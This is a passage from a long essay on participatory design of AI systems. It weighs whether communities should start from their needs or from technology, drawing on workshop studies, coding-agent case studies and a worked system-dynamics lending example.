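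Bratteteig and Wagner conclude that users have the most scope when they create choices and evaluate results, while designers are in a strong position when the system is built because they have the necessary skills. They do not say that whoever creates the choices holds the most power, but their framework gives a good reason to think so, because the later activities can work only with options that somebody has already put forward. If the housing association offers its tenants a choice of text messages, emails or an app, they can select one, help to build it and judge how well it works, but the rent will still be due on the 1st because changing the date was not one of the options.

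In Sisom, however, the children created many choices and still had little control. The project leader had already defined the vision, and the list of symptoms the children translated came from medical practice. The person who decides which problem the choices must solve therefore seems to have the most control. Bratteteig and Wagner observe that a project's vision is often set in the funding proposal. They want participants to be able to discuss and change that vision, including the decision to aim for an IT solution at all.

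They also warn against judging a project only by how many decisions people shared. Sisom, for example, gave sick children a way to describe their symptoms in their own language, and the hospital recorded what they said. Evaluation can also shift a design. In IPCity, a project on tools for discussing urban sites, professional planners wanted objects shown precisely to scale. Most ordinary citizens at the workshops saw no need for this, which strengthened the designers' decision to give precision a low priority.

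### How a workshop shapes the answers

In 1991 the sociologist Steve Woolgar argued that designers "configure the user" by defining who future users will be and constraining what they are likely to do. In *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams describe how widely other researchers took up the idea. They also criticise the evidence for it, because Woolgar studied only part of the design phase and did not follow the technology into use.

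Vines, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Configuring Participation*, apply a similar idea to the participants in design. Funders influence a project through their calls for proposals, and researchers then decide whom to invite, where to meet and what to do there. Facilitators organise the activities, lead the discussion and interpret the results. In one of the researchers' projects, the older participants came from a panel that had taken part in university studies for over 20 years, many of them about memory. Some suspected that the designers were testing them too. When the team gave them packs of creative activities to take home, they called them "homework" and dutifully completed everything, which left the team unsure how much the answers were worth.

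Vines and colleagues compare shared control in design to an art installation in which two musicians performed inside a box with a touch-sensitive front. The audience could change the sounds and images by touching the front, but only within limits the artists had programmed. A single question can limit a workshop in the same way. If the housing association's facilitator asks "How might an app help you pay on time?", tenants will probably talk about reminders. If the facilitator asks "What happened the last time you paid late?", someone is more likely to mention when they get paid.

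Examples can also steer people. In the Sisom project, the designers picked some of the children's ideas, had a graphic designer polish them, and brought them back looking beautiful and finished. Bratteteig and Wagner judged that this "seduced" the children into confirming certain choices. Because the children had produced the original ideas, a report on the project could still truthfully have credited them with the design.

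Participants can also influence the process. In *Reconfiguring the user* (2000), Mackay and colleagues studied a method of software development that involves users throughout, and found that users and the designers' own organisations configure the designers in turn. A tenant can answer the question about the app by complaining about the due date, and a good facilitator will write it down, but the facilitator then needs somewhere to send the complaint. Vines and colleagues do not expect researchers to become neutral, but want them to state their agendas openly and let participants question a project's assumptions.

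### The work of explaining and proving

Scheall and Crutchfield use "epistemic burden" to mean a gap in a person's own knowledge, which a chief executive can have as easily as a tenant. Pierre and colleagues use the same term for the work that research places on a community when its members have to explain or prove what they already know. This work falls on people with less power, and somebody else usually benefits from it. A tenant who doesn't know how to change a model has an epistemic burden in Scheall and Crutchfield's sense. If the engineers ask her for six months of bank statements to prove when her wages arrive, they give her one in the sense that Pierre and colleagues use.

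Pierre and colleagues distinguish three kinds, which they illustrate with two projects involving groups that oppose police brutality:

1. **Teaching the researchers.** People spend energy on educating outsiders that they could have used for their own work. In the Los Angeles project on official records of police killings, the researchers' focus on those records drew attention away from the work that local groups were already doing.
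2. **Not being taken seriously.** Listeners treat people who describe their own oppression as inarticulate, angry or unreasonable. The Los Angeles researchers were not openly hostile, but they admit to neglecting both the groups' own accounts and their call for abolition. They count this neglect as a form of the same burden, which stretches the definition.
3. **Losing the credit.** Researchers win recognition for work that communities made possible, and the communities stay unrecognised.

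The third kind comes from a later project, in which student researchers profiled 73 community organisations in Southern California and looked for partners among them. In March 2020 they interviewed an organiser from a youth group that had attended the earlier Los Angeles event. The group was led by families of people killed by the police, and had successfully lobbied California to open reports of such killings to public requests. Volunteers read the reports and copied the details into a database, which academics and journalists then used without crediting the group, often leaving out the victims' names. Academics also won grants for this kind of work, which, the organiser said, "completely wiped away all the work the families had been doing". She was still interested in help from computer scientists, but had deep misgivings.

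This is one interview with one organisation, and Pierre and colleagues do not claim that it represents others. Their philosophical labels are also unreliable, since the introduction and the literature review use "testimonial" and "hermeneutical" injustice in opposite ways. Their self-criticism is more persuasive when it is specific. For example, they had named the first project after "police-officer involved homicide", the phrase they saw most often in official datasets. They later learned that the Los Angeles police had coined the term "officer-involved homicide", which obscures who killed whom.

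The two senses can conflict. The housing association's engineers could reduce their ignorance by asking tenants to explain how tenancies work, but that would add to the tenants' unpaid labour. The engineers could avoid adding much of that labour by first reading the tenancy agreement and talking to the housing officers, whose job already includes answering such questions. Pierre and colleagues likewise urge researchers to prepare before they approach a community.

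Groups sometimes try to prove their claims themselves because officials listen to data. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) retells a story from the activist Sarah T. Hamid, whose network was collecting its own data on police technology. The members noticed blank cells in their spreadsheets and became obsessed with filling them. After a week, they asked themselves why. Learning to use a tool had changed what they thought they needed to know. Learning about AI could have the same effect on a community.

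### Does AI literacy widen the choice?

Training participants is the usual remedy for unequal knowledge. Vines and colleagues point out that the earliest Scandinavian projects involved very little design. They mostly taught workers and union officials what computers could do, to help them bargain with management. These people already had their own aims and a union to pursue them.

Whether today's courses have a similar effect probably depends on what they teach. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), which asked people to judge possible uses of AI, found that those who used AI frequently were more accepting of it, while those who understood its ethics and limitations were less accepting. The study compared different people, so it cannot prove that a course would change anyone's mind. But its results suggest that practice with chatbots and lessons on their failures may have opposite effects on acceptance,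 even though both are called AI literacy.

A course can also raise people's confidence both in using AI and in weighing in on its deployment. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a university course after which participants rated themselves 1.24 points higher on being equipped to apply AI in their work and 1.29 points higher on being prepared to "weigh in on the deployment of AI in products that affect me". These are self-ratings by people who completed the final survey, and people who feel prepared to object may still have no meeting at which to do so. Some people auditing the course had wanted more instruction in using AI tools.

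Other training leans more clearly towards technology. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluates one-off workshops in three schools. It measures pupils' understanding of bias and privacy, but also whether they become more interested in science and technology careers. That is a reasonable aim for a school, but a tenants' meeting needs something else. A workshop in *When no one shows up (at first)* (2025) began with a ten-minute talk on hype, bias and the habit of seeing technology as the answer to everything. Participants were then asked "Question Zero": is an AI system necessary here at all? This question allows people to consider other options, though the opening talk may itself steer them towards scepticism.

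*Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) defines AI literacy to include the ability to refuse AI as well as to use it. The researchers built BizChat, a tool that helps small business owners write business plans, and introduced it in four workshops at a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh. The workshops were about business planning, with AI as one way to produce a draft. Thirty people used the tool, and the researchers interviewed ten. BizChat helped owners put their ideas into the "business language" that funders expect, and one jewellery designer used her plan to get into a grant-backed fashion week. But people worried about how easy it was, because writing a plan is partly a way of thinking through the business. Participants helped one another edit the drafts and judge when plausible text was wrong.

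The project gave owners a real choice about whether and how to use AI, but it did not present every option to the people who could act on it. Funders could also ask small businesses for shorter plans in ordinary English, and teaching applicants about AI will not make funders think of that. Similarly, a course on AI for the housing association's tenants would not teach its engineers about due dates. Training participants closes only one of the two gaps in knowledge, and it may do little to counter a shared belief that AI is inevitable. In *Disentangling power and decision-making in participatory design*, Bratteteig and Wagner count expert knowledge as only one source of power, along with others such as the allocation of resources.

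### Building software without engineers

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and revise software from instructions in ordinary language, may also narrow the gap. With them, a community can try out an idea without first persuading a technical team. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, recommends exploring this approach so that communities depend less on researchers as intermediaries.

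*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation platform built within the Hula community in Papua New Guinea, whose language has about 10,000 speakers. In a WhatsApp group about the language, members were discussing whether AI could speed up a long-running effort to translate the Bible. They would need a large collection of translated sentences, so a member with a technical background but no training as a web developer used AI coding assistants to build a platform for collecting them. The technology cost less than $20, not counting anyone's time. So far, 77 translators have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs, which the WhatsApp group's administrators review. The platform also accepts voice recordings because some elders are uncomfortable writing Hula.

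The people who raised the idea of using AI were speakers of the language with a task of their own, and they shaped the software around the way their group already worked. The project could still look tool-first, because AI was discussed almost from the start. An outside team might not have known that elders preferred to speak, or might have learned it only after the first version failed.

Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, gave five blind and low-vision people an app through which they could ask a coding agent for tools that use a phone's camera. In two months they made 37 tools, including one that identifies an Uber ride and one that interprets hand gestures, which no commercial product did for them. The researchers argue that blind people already have clear ideas about what they want but have lacked an accessible way to build it. Although all five were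 comfortable with technology, they ran into conflicting specifications and the limits of the underlying models. They also struggled to check the results, because people who cannot see an image often cannot confirm what a tool reports about it. The app made only camera tools, so the researchers had chosen the type of tool before participants asked for anything.

People with less technical experience can also build software with AI. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian primary school teacher, one of its authors, who had never developed software. She built an app that she and her colleagues needed for organising school trips, although she had to find and correct significant mistakes the AI made. Her AI training led directly to more use of AI, because the online course she took from Google ended with building the app in Google's own tool.

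Even when coding is easier, people still need to know what to ask for. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) warns that people who build software by prompting may neither inspect the code nor know how to specify that disabled people should be able to use the software. In Scheall and Crutchfield's terms, the agent has lightened the burden of writing code, but builders still can't consider a requirement they have never heard of. A good agent could bring up accessibility unprompted, but the builder would then depend on the agent's developer to have thought of it.

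Feng, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, distinguish access, the ability to produce software, from control, which includes the ability to inspect, maintain and govern it. They argue that AI widens access, while control may become concentrated among the companies that own the models and platforms. Their paper draws on a single panel of academic and industry experts, which included no community groups. Vavanagi shows that a community can govern a platform that one of its members built with AI, at least while that member is willing to maintain it.

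Coding agents could also make communities themselves more inclined to start from a tool. If people choose between options partly by how much they would have to learn, they will be more likely to choose software as it gets easier to build, while a tenancy agreement stays as hard to change as before. Tenants could build a rent reminder app in a day and might never try to change the due date. But language models can fill other gaps in knowledge too. The same tenants could ask one how to get the due date moved and have it draft the letter to the landlord.

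## Is it better to start from needs than from technology?

The obvious remedy for tool-first design is to start with people's needs. The housing association from the rent example would find out why its tenants pay late before anyone mentioned software. Some designers think this is the wrong order, at least for a team that hopes to make something new. They argue that people rarely ask for an invention before it exists, and that those who don't know what a technology can do often ask for things nobody can build.

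### Did anybody need the telephone?

Don Norman, a design researcher who had worked at Apple, makes the boldest version of this argument in *Technology First, Needs Last* (2010). He lists ten inventions that changed society, including the aeroplane, the telephone, the personal computer and text messaging, and concludes that research into people's needs played no part in any of them. In his account, engineers invent things because a new technology has made them possible, companies turn some of them into products, and people come to need a few of those products over the following decades. For example, Thomas Edison founded a company to sell the phonograph within months of inventing it, and announced that he had created the paperless office. A competitor, Emile Berliner, later saw that it was better suited to playing recorded music.

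Norman's list is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it contains only successes that he chose himself. Most of the ten also predate design research as a profession, so their inventors had no design researchers to consult. The conclusion also depends on what counts as a need. Norman remarks that civilisation managed for thousands of years without flush toilets or indoor plumbing. Nobody needed a flush toilet before it existed, but people did need to keep sewage out of their drinking water, and researchers could have discovered that by studying a town with cholera.

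*Is Design Research Useless for Innovation?*, a December 2009 blog post replying to Norman, similarly argues that researchers should look past what people say they want and find out "what they actually need by watching what they do". Its example is Twitter, which used no complex technology and adapted an existing kind of service to a particular need.

Norman also limits his own claim. He cites estimates that 90% to 95% of radical new products fail, and says companies gain most often from small improvements, where watching people at work is most useful. In a later post, he adds that radical innovation can also come from changing what a product means to people, as Swatch did by turning the watch into a fashion item.

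With these limits, the argument gives little support to most tool-first community projects. A team that brings a language model to a food bank is applying an existing invention, and Norman thinks research with customers is useful once a product has a direction. The failure rates he cites also make it important to consider who bears the loss when an idea fails. Apple survived the failure of the Newton, its early pen-based computer, but food bank staff can't get back the evenings they spent helping to design a forecast that nobody uses.

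Another, more basic reply is that Norman explains where new products come from, whereas critics of tool-first design ask who should decide about them. Cars, one of his examples, changed the streets even for people who never bought one. Even if no survey of needs could have produced the car, a town could still have asked its residents how much street space to give cars.

### Matchmaking

Sara Bly and Elizabeth Churchill proposed a more modest way to start from technology in 1999. Their method, matchmaking, is for designers who already have a prototype and want to find people it would serve. Liu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered NLP Fact-checking*, describe its four steps, which might go as follows for a company with software that turns speech into text:

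1. The designers describe what the technology can do. It writes down speech within seconds but makes mistakes in noisy places.
2. They connect this capability with activities, such as taking notes, filling in forms or following a conversation that one can't hear well.
3. They look for places where people do these things. One is the housing association's repairs line, where staff type up every call.
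4. They check whether the task really suits the technology. If most tenants ring from busy streets, it may not.

The fourth step allows a search for matches to end without one. If transcription doesn't suit the repairs line, the company can try a court or a school next, so it has less reason to talk the association into a poor match than a team whose grant pays only for a housing tool. But the check only establishes whether the task fits the technology, not whether something else would fit the task better. Transcription could work perfectly on the repairs line while tenants who speak little English would much rather have an interpreter.

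In the original method, designers and developers did most of the matching. Liu and colleagues wanted the people who would use the technology to do more of it, and tried this with 22 professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers had adopted few of the AI tools researchers had built for them, partly because the tools simplified their work to automate it. Participants therefore began by setting out their workflow and their goals at each stage. The researchers used simple visual explanations to teach them "just enough" about AI techniques such as sorting and summarising text, and the group then looked for places where these might help.

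The sessions produced 11 ideas. Earlier research had concentrated on choosing and verifying claims, but the fact-checkers also wanted help preparing for misinformation before it spread and noticing their own biases. Participants who learn about a technology can therefore direct it towards problems that its developers had overlooked. The ideas had not been turned into products, so it is unclear whether fact-checkers would use the resulting tools. The study was also limited to language technology from the outset, so its matches could not include other solutions, such as hiring more reporters.

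### Two workshops in intensive care

Researchers who study how teams come up with AI products, among them Nur Yildirim and Qian Yang, have repeatedly described data scientists proposing systems that nobody wants, and designers and domain experts proposing systems that nobody can build. In *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024) tried starting from needs and starting from technology within one team of 22 people, made up of doctors, nurses and other healthcare experts, data scientists, and human-computer interaction researchers. The team wanted to find good uses for the records it had from 39 intensive care units in 18 American hospitals.

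The team held two brainstorming workshops, each lasting two hours and involving 15 to 17 members. The first began with needs. Participants responded to prompts such as how to reduce the burden of documentation, and the organisers encouraged them to forget about technical limits. The second also considered needs, but it opened with familiar examples of what AI can do, most of them useful even when the AI is sometimes wrong. A spam filter sorts emails into two groups, so the organisers asked what clinicians might want to sort into two groups. A nurse practitioner suggested "sick" patients and "busy" patients. An extremely ill patient may need few procedures, while a less sick patient with several weeping wounds can take up much of a nurse's shift. Telling them apart might help staff share out the work more sensibly.

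| | Needs only | Needs and AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Clinical decisions and documentation | Also coordination, workload, supplies and alerts |
| Difficulty | Most ideas were hard to build | More ideas seemed easy to build |
| Value | About half seemed useful for critical care | More combined low effort with potentially high value |
| Accuracy required | Often near perfect | Often moderate |

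One idea from the first workshop was to predict when a nurse and a doctor would disagree about whether a patient should have a particular assessment. The team thought this would be useful only if the system caught about nine in ten disagreements. An idea from the second workshop was to suggest an order for visiting patients on the morning round. This could save time even with some mistakes, because the doctors would still see every patient.

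This is encouraging for people who want to start from capabilities, but the comparison is weak. The same team did both workshops in the same order, so practice could explain some of the improvement, as Yildirim and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers themselves also assessed the ideas, partly with a chart they had devised, and the examples came from a brainstorming kit they had developed. The clinicians and data scientists did not notice that the ideas had improved until the lead human-computer interaction researcher showed them the assessment. They had found the second workshop repetitive, and the clinical lead wondered why the team was starting over. Only a few of the new ideas could be built with the records the team had.

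In a third workshop, the team worked through 12 ideas in detail, and the clinicians' knowledge changed what the AI would predict. The team had thought of predicting whether a patient could safely come off a ventilator, a difficult and dangerous judgement. It settled on predicting whether a patient was eligible for the awakening and breathing tests that staff already use to make that decision. If staff miss one of these tests during a shift, the patient may spend another day on the ventilator. The clinicians also warned that the sedation scores in the records, which data scientists working alone could easily have used to train a model, were unreliable. Nobody had ever corrected the scores, because doctors looked at the patient instead.

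The study shows how a team can find better ideas for AI, but not whether AI was the best response to the ward's problems. Yildirim and colleagues consider it a shortcoming of the first workshop that some ideas did not require AI. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, a 2026 paper on the design of everyday AI, likewise lists "focusing on problems that do not need AI" among the drawbacks of starting from users. This is a drawback for a team whose job is to find uses for a dataset, but it may not be one for patients, who took no part in the workshops. A patient who spends an extra day on a ventilator because nobody had time for a breathing test might be helped more by another respiratory therapist.

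A later study, *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), looked at choosing between ideas rather than generating them. It gave professionals who develop AI products a set of ideas for education and a structured way to compare them. The professionals weighed each idea's benefits against the risks that it wouldn't work, would cost too much, would put off its users or would do harm. The ideas included a system that marks essays and a camera that watches pupils' faces during exams for signs of cheating. Participants were willing to consider harm this early and could agree on ideas with low risks and high benefits. A group could use this method to reject the exam camera, but the alternatives also used AI. Participants said they didn't often brainstorm new products in their own jobs, and Jung and colleagues wondered who was doing that work.

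Both this study and the one in intensive care repeat the claim that about 85% of AI projects fail, and use it to argue for better ideas at the start. The figure is less reliable than it looks, because one of the sources Jung and colleagues cite for it is an article about a prediction by the consultancy Gartner. Even an exact failure rate would not show whether it is better to start from needs or from technology, because nobody has compared the failure rates of projects that started each way.

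The argument from feasibility is also getting weaker, because the more AI can do, the less a team gains by restricting discussion to what is currently possible. One idea from the first intensive care workshop was an assistant that transcribes clinicians' conversations, and several companies now sell such assistants to hospitals. Better models do not remove every limit, however, because some errors are in the data, such as a sedation score that a nurse entered carelessly.

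### Discovering a need by trying something

A stronger reason to introduce technology early is that people may not know what they need until they have something to try. Researchers can help them find out with technology probes, which are simple working devices placed in people's everyday lives. Hilary Hutchinson and colleagues introduced the method in 2003 with families in France, Sweden and the United States. One probe let relatives in different households write notes to each other on a shared screen, and another let them exchange snapshots. The researchers wanted to test the technology outside the laboratory, learn about family life, and give everyone ideas for other designs. They kept the devices simple and open-ended so that families could find their own uses.

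The housing association could try something similar by giving twenty tenants a number they can text about their rent. Suppose most of the messages in the first month ask whether it's all right to pay on the 5th. The association has now learned of a problem with the due date, which tenants might never have mentioned in a workshop about "housing needs", and it can change the date and shut the number down.

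This process starts from a device, but the device is cheap and the association hasn't committed to keeping it. However, a probe easily turns into a prototype. If the association has already promised its board a messaging service, staff will probably read the messages as evidence of demand for one. A probe also picks up only the needs that people can express through it. Tenants who don't send text messages will appear to have no problems with their rent, and tenants who do are unlikely to text the association to suggest a rent strike.

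### What people won't say in a workshop

Starting from needs is also difficult, because people do not always tell researchers what they need. In *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) look back on two series of workshops they ran in Chicago. The first brought together 13 Black residents of a senior centre, aged 65 to 79 and living on less than $20,000 a year, for five sessions about health. To prepare, some of the researchers had spent months volunteering at the centre, and the team planned the activities with a member of its staff.

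Even so, participants found the markers and coloured pencils belittling. One compared the session to "an elementary school activity", and others asked whether the researchers thought they couldn't express themselves like educated people. They also disliked brainstorming without constraints. A shortage of money limited almost everything they could do about their health, so ideas that ignored money seemed useless to them. Unconstrained brainstorming had also caused trouble for the intensive care team, because clinicians who ignored technical limits came up with systems that nobody could build. Reminding them what AI could do helped. A list of AI capabilities would not have solved the Chicago residents' problem, because they still wouldn't have known who would pay for their ideas.

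Some residents kept their needs to themselves. They were wary of complaining about mould in the carpets, for example, because they feared management might not renew their leases. Several distrusted Northwestern University, where two of the researchers worked. One remembered a time when "Northwestern would use us for studies but we couldn't get medical help".

The second series was two workshops about the city's use of technology, with 55 participants from other neighbourhoods. Audio recordings showed that residents told fuller stories to the person beside them than to the whole table. Speaking openly about the causes of a local problem could implicate somebody they knew, which might damage a friendship or even put them in danger. The sticky notes from such a session record what people were willing to say in front of their neighbours and people from a university, and may leave out their most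 serious needs.

Harrington and colleagues had designed both series to discuss residents' need for technology, so even these workshops did not begin with a completely open question. The older residents still talked about cleaner streets, fresh food and better maintenance, and their mock-ups included a petition to the housing authority. Harrington and colleagues accept this as a proper result of design work and argue that researchers should judge solutions, including those without new technology, by the community's standards of success. They also point out that much of their field's funding comes from organisations that prioritise computing and engineering.

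Harrington and colleagues were reflecting on their own workshops and had no comparison group, so they can't say how often such problems occur. But they had good reason to want the workshops to succeed, which makes their account of the failures more believable.

### Whose needs?

The phrase "community needs" also suggests that everyone in a community has the same needs. Moving the rent day from the 1st to the 7th would suit tenants who get their wages on the 5th. Tenants whose benefits arrive on the 28th would have to keep the rent money for an extra week, and some would rather pay before they can spend it. If the association asks only the chair of the tenants' committee, a pensioner who has never paid late, it may hear that the current date is fine. Letting each tenant choose a date could satisfy both groups, but someone would have to pay for the extra administration.

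The civic technology workshops in Chicago show how easily a project can mistake the people who attend for the whole community. Harrington and colleagues wanted to understand the barriers facing lower-income African-American and Latino residents, and local organisations recruited the participants. Of the 37 people who filled in a survey, 25 identified as Black, 3 as white and 1 as Latino, while 8 did not answer. At least 34 had some college education. Household incomes ranged from under $10,000 to over $150,000, with an average between $60,000 and $69,000. The 18 participants who did not fill in the survey may have been different. Everyone there could speak about their own life, but a project that took its aims from these workshops might have missed what poorer and Spanish-speaking residents wanted.

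Participants in the same workshops listed both gun violence and the overuse of monitoring technology among their neighbourhoods' problems. One person could hold both views, but a shopkeeper might also want a police camera on a corner where a teenager already feels watched. If a facilitator records both concerns as "safety", the label hides their disagreement, and a technical team can choose whichever meaning suits its tool.

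Leaders and go-betweens can't be relied on to settle such questions for everyone. In the wildlife project described earlier, a senior official loved the idea of AI while the rangers wanted better shoes. At the senior centre in Chicago, the staff member who helped plan the workshops knew the residents well but did not foresee that they would find the coloured pencils insulting. Leaders still have a role, since they may be the only people with the authority to sign an agreement, and residents may have elected them. A team can work with leaders and also consult the people who will live with the result, speaking to them separately and in private.

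Disagreement among residents is not a reason to start from technology. A team that arrives offering a camera will still face the disagreement between the shopkeeper and the teenager, and will have taken a side before hearing from either. But because residents disagree, a project's organisers can't justify their choices merely by saying that they came from the community. They should be able to say which residents wanted what, and how they decided between them.

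### Needs, damage and assets

Eve Tuck, an Unangax̂ scholar of Indigenous education, has a deeper objection to defining a community by its needs. In her 2009 open letter "Suspending Damage", she criticised research that documents a community's pain and losses to win help for it. Researchers often do this with good intentions, and communities cooperate because proof of harm can persuade a government to pay or to change a law. Tuck argued that outsiders, and eventually the people themselves, come to see the community as broken, and she doubted that the gains were worth this long-term harm. She called for research based on desire, which would cover people's hopes, knowledge and contradictions as well as what they have suffered. Communities also have to do the work of proving the damage, as Pierre and colleagues found with the families of people killed by the police.

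Her objection is particularly relevant to AI, because a list of deficits is easy to turn into a list of things to predict. "Tenants who fall behind with their rent" describes people who need help, but it can also serve unchanged as a model's target variable. A project that starts from this need is already close to giving every tenant a risk score, even before anyone has built a model.

Assets-based design begins instead with what people already have and do well. The idea comes from community development, where John Kretzmann and John McKnight popularised it in the 1990s. In their second series of workshops, Harrington and colleagues asked residents to mark their neighbourhood's assets and problems on a large map. The assets included parks and good public transport. A similar map of a block of flats might show a retired bookkeeper who already helps her neighbours with official letters. The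 housing association could pay her to do this for a few hours a week. That idea would be unlikely to come up in a meeting about late payers.

The approach can also be misused. City officials who hear about a neighbourhood's strengths may decide that it can manage without help. The Chicago residents also reported a lack of grocery stores, which local resourcefulness can't make up for. Mapping assets and problems together, as Harrington and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but it doesn't determine whether the answer should be an AI system, a bookkeeper or a supermarket.

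### When is it defensible to start from technology?

The answer depends mostly on whether people can refuse the technology without losing anything else. A fact-checker who dislikes every idea in a workshop can go back to work as before. But a tenant who objects to a risk score can't easily move to another landlord, and a patient on a ventilator can't choose another ward. The more people depend on an organisation, the less their cooperation shows that they wanted its tool. In such cases, the organisation should have a good reason for starting from technology, and should give the power to refuse it to people who don't depend on the organisation for their home or their care.

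Participants also need to see alternatives that don't involve AI. The second intensive care workshop suggests that concrete examples help people think of possibilities, and the method doesn't require every example to be software. The housing association could show its tenants cards labelled "sort messages by urgency" and "predict who will pay late" alongside others labelled "change the due date" and "open the office on Thursday evenings". For the options without AI to be more than token ones, tenants would need to know roughly what each option costs and whether the association would really do it.

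The team that brings the technology should bear most of the losses if it fails. It can pay participants for their time, keep the first trial small and set aside money for removing the system. The inventors Norman describes mainly risked their own money and their investors', but a university that tests a chatbot on a charity's clients also risks the charity's reputation, so it should not expect the charity to cover the financial losses too.

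Starting from the technology can make sense when it is coming anyway. The typographers in UTOPIA knew that newspapers were buying computers, and the Danish literature teachers had pupils who were already using chatbots. Both groups wanted some control over the technology, and waiting for an open discussion of needs would have left them with tools that other people had designed. But the argument is easy to abuse, since a company that sells chatbots will also describe them as inevitable. It is more convincing when the people affected make it, or when the technology is visibly in use around them.

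By these standards, the speech-to-text company has a reasonable case for visiting the housing association. It can accept a refusal and look elsewhere, and a month's trial on the repairs line would do the tenants little harm if they could still ask for a person to take notes. The intensive care team also had good reasons to ask what its records could be used for, and clinicians in the room could reject an idea. If the hospital later had to choose between paying for the model and hiring another respiratory therapist, the workshops would not help it much, because they compared AI ideas only with other AI ideas.

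## How can a community define the problem before a tool is chosen?

The hospital that has to choose between a model and another respiratory therapist needs to describe its problem without mentioning either. Two methods aim to help with this. In community-based system dynamics, people draw a diagram of causes and effects and can then test possible changes in a simulation. In the Learning Futures Workshop, which Chang and Dudy's team ran with high-school pupils, people imagine how they would like to work together before technology is introduced.

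### Drawing causes as loops

Jay Forrester, who had worked on control systems and aircraft simulators, developed system dynamics in the 1950s to explain swings in companies' orders and inventories. He later modelled cities, and critics objected that the model reflected his own assumptions rather than those of the people who lived there. Practitioners responded by building models with the people concerned. Community-based system dynamics also tries to teach those people to build models themselves.

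As Martin and colleagues describe it, a group begins with a "reference mode", a graph of how something has changed over time and how people hope or fear it will change in future. Choosing what to plot does much to define the problem. A lender might plot its profits, while borrowers might plot how much money they have left at the end of the month. Martin and colleagues warn against choosing a quantity just because data on it exist, as CarCorp did with credit scores.

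The group then draws a causal loop diagram, in which arrows link causes to effects. In Martin and colleagues' example, which is about lending based on credit scores, the arrow from payments to the average score gets a plus sign, because the two move in the same direction. The arrow from defaults to the average score gets a minus sign, because more defaults mean a lower score. The signs don't indicate whether a change is good or bad. Together, the arrows form two loops:

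- **A reinforcing loop:** when borrowers make payments, scores rise, more people get loans, and there are more borrowers to make payments. Such a loop amplifies change in either direction, so falling scores can also lead to fewer loans and fewer payments.
- **A balancing loop:** more borrowers mean more defaults, which lower scores. Fewer people then get loans, so there are fewer defaults. A balancing loop counteracts change.

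People also mark delays, such as the months before a repayment improves a score. Martin and colleagues encourage them to include every relevant factor, even if nobody has data on it, because leaving one out amounts to assuming it has no effect.

To run a simulation, the group has to separate stocks from flows. A stock builds up or drains away, like water in a bath, and flows fill or empty it. The number of borrowers is a stock. New loans add to it, and people leave it by paying off their loans or defaulting:

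borrowers next year = borrowers this year + new loans − loans paid off − defaults

### Three years of lending

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. A lender has 100 borrowers in a poor neighbourhood, where the average credit score is 550. The group building the model agrees on three rules:

1. The lender makes one new loan a year for every point by which the average score exceeds 500, so it makes 50 in the first year.
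2. Loans last two years. In the end, 60% of borrowers repay and 40% default, so each year 30% of current borrowers pay off their loans and 20% default.
3. Each default lowers the average score by one point, and every five borrowers who keep up their payments raise it by one.

In the first year, 50 people take out loans, 30 pay theirs off and 20 default, so there are still 100 borrowers. The 20 defaults lower the average score by 20 points, and the other 80 borrowers raise it by 16, so the average falls to 546. The lender therefore makes only 46 new loans in the second year, and the number of borrowers falls to 96. By the end of the third year, it is down to 90.

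A lender with a credit-scoring model might respond by lowering its minimum score by 20 points, which would add 20 loans a year. But the group's own model also includes the length of the loans. Doubling it from two years to four would halve the share of borrowers who pay off their loans each year, from 30% to 15%, and the share who default, from 20% to 10%.

| | Borrowers after years 1, 2 and 3 | Average score after years 1, 2 and 3 | Defaults in three years |
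|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100, 96, 90 | 546, 542, 538 | 59 |
| Lower threshold | 120, 126, 124 | 546, 541, 536 | 69 |
| Longer loans | 125, 152, 182 | 558, 568, 580 | 38 |

Lowering the threshold lets more people borrow, but more of them default, and the average score ends up slightly lower than if the lender had done nothing. Longer loans make the reinforcing loop work in the borrowers' favour, because more people are making payments and fewer default each year. This remedy requires only a change to the loan contract and no AI, so a team hired to improve the scoring model would have had little reason to consider it.

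The results in the illustration also depend heavily on the rules. 40% of borrowers still default eventually, so longer loans postpone many defaults without preventing them. Borrowers would probably also pay interest for longer. A borrower in the group might object to this or suggest smaller loans, and the group could then change the model and run it again.

Martin and colleagues simulated 20 years of lending to two groups, one with an 80% chance of repaying and the other with a 60% chance, and changed the policy in year 10. Lowering the lending threshold and giving people with low scores longer loans raised the lender's profits by almost the same amount. Longer loans also raised average scores in both groups, especially the one less likely to repay. The gap between the groups widened under the lower threshold, which Martin and colleagues present as a harmful effect of the policy. But the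 scores followed almost the same paths without a policy change, so the gap was already growing and the lower threshold did little to stop it.

No borrowers helped build this example, which starts with a lender using machine learning to seek higher profits. It demonstrates the calculations well but doesn't show what happens when a community defines the problem.

### Mental healthcare in Afghanistan

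Public health researchers have used the method for longer. In *Community based system dynamic as an approach for understanding and acting on messy problems*, Trani, Ballard and colleagues (2016) used it to study why so few Afghans with mental illness received care. Fourteen staff members of an organisation that ran a rehabilitation programme for disabled people took part in seven sessions in 2014 and 2015.

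The participants first had to agree on what they meant by mental illness, because Dari and Pashto had no exact term for it. *Dewana* is an insult meaning "mad", and *rawani* also covers intellectual disability. They chose *rawani* but limited it to severe psychological problems. They then named factors that affected care, voted for the most important ones and drew the links between them on large sheets of paper.

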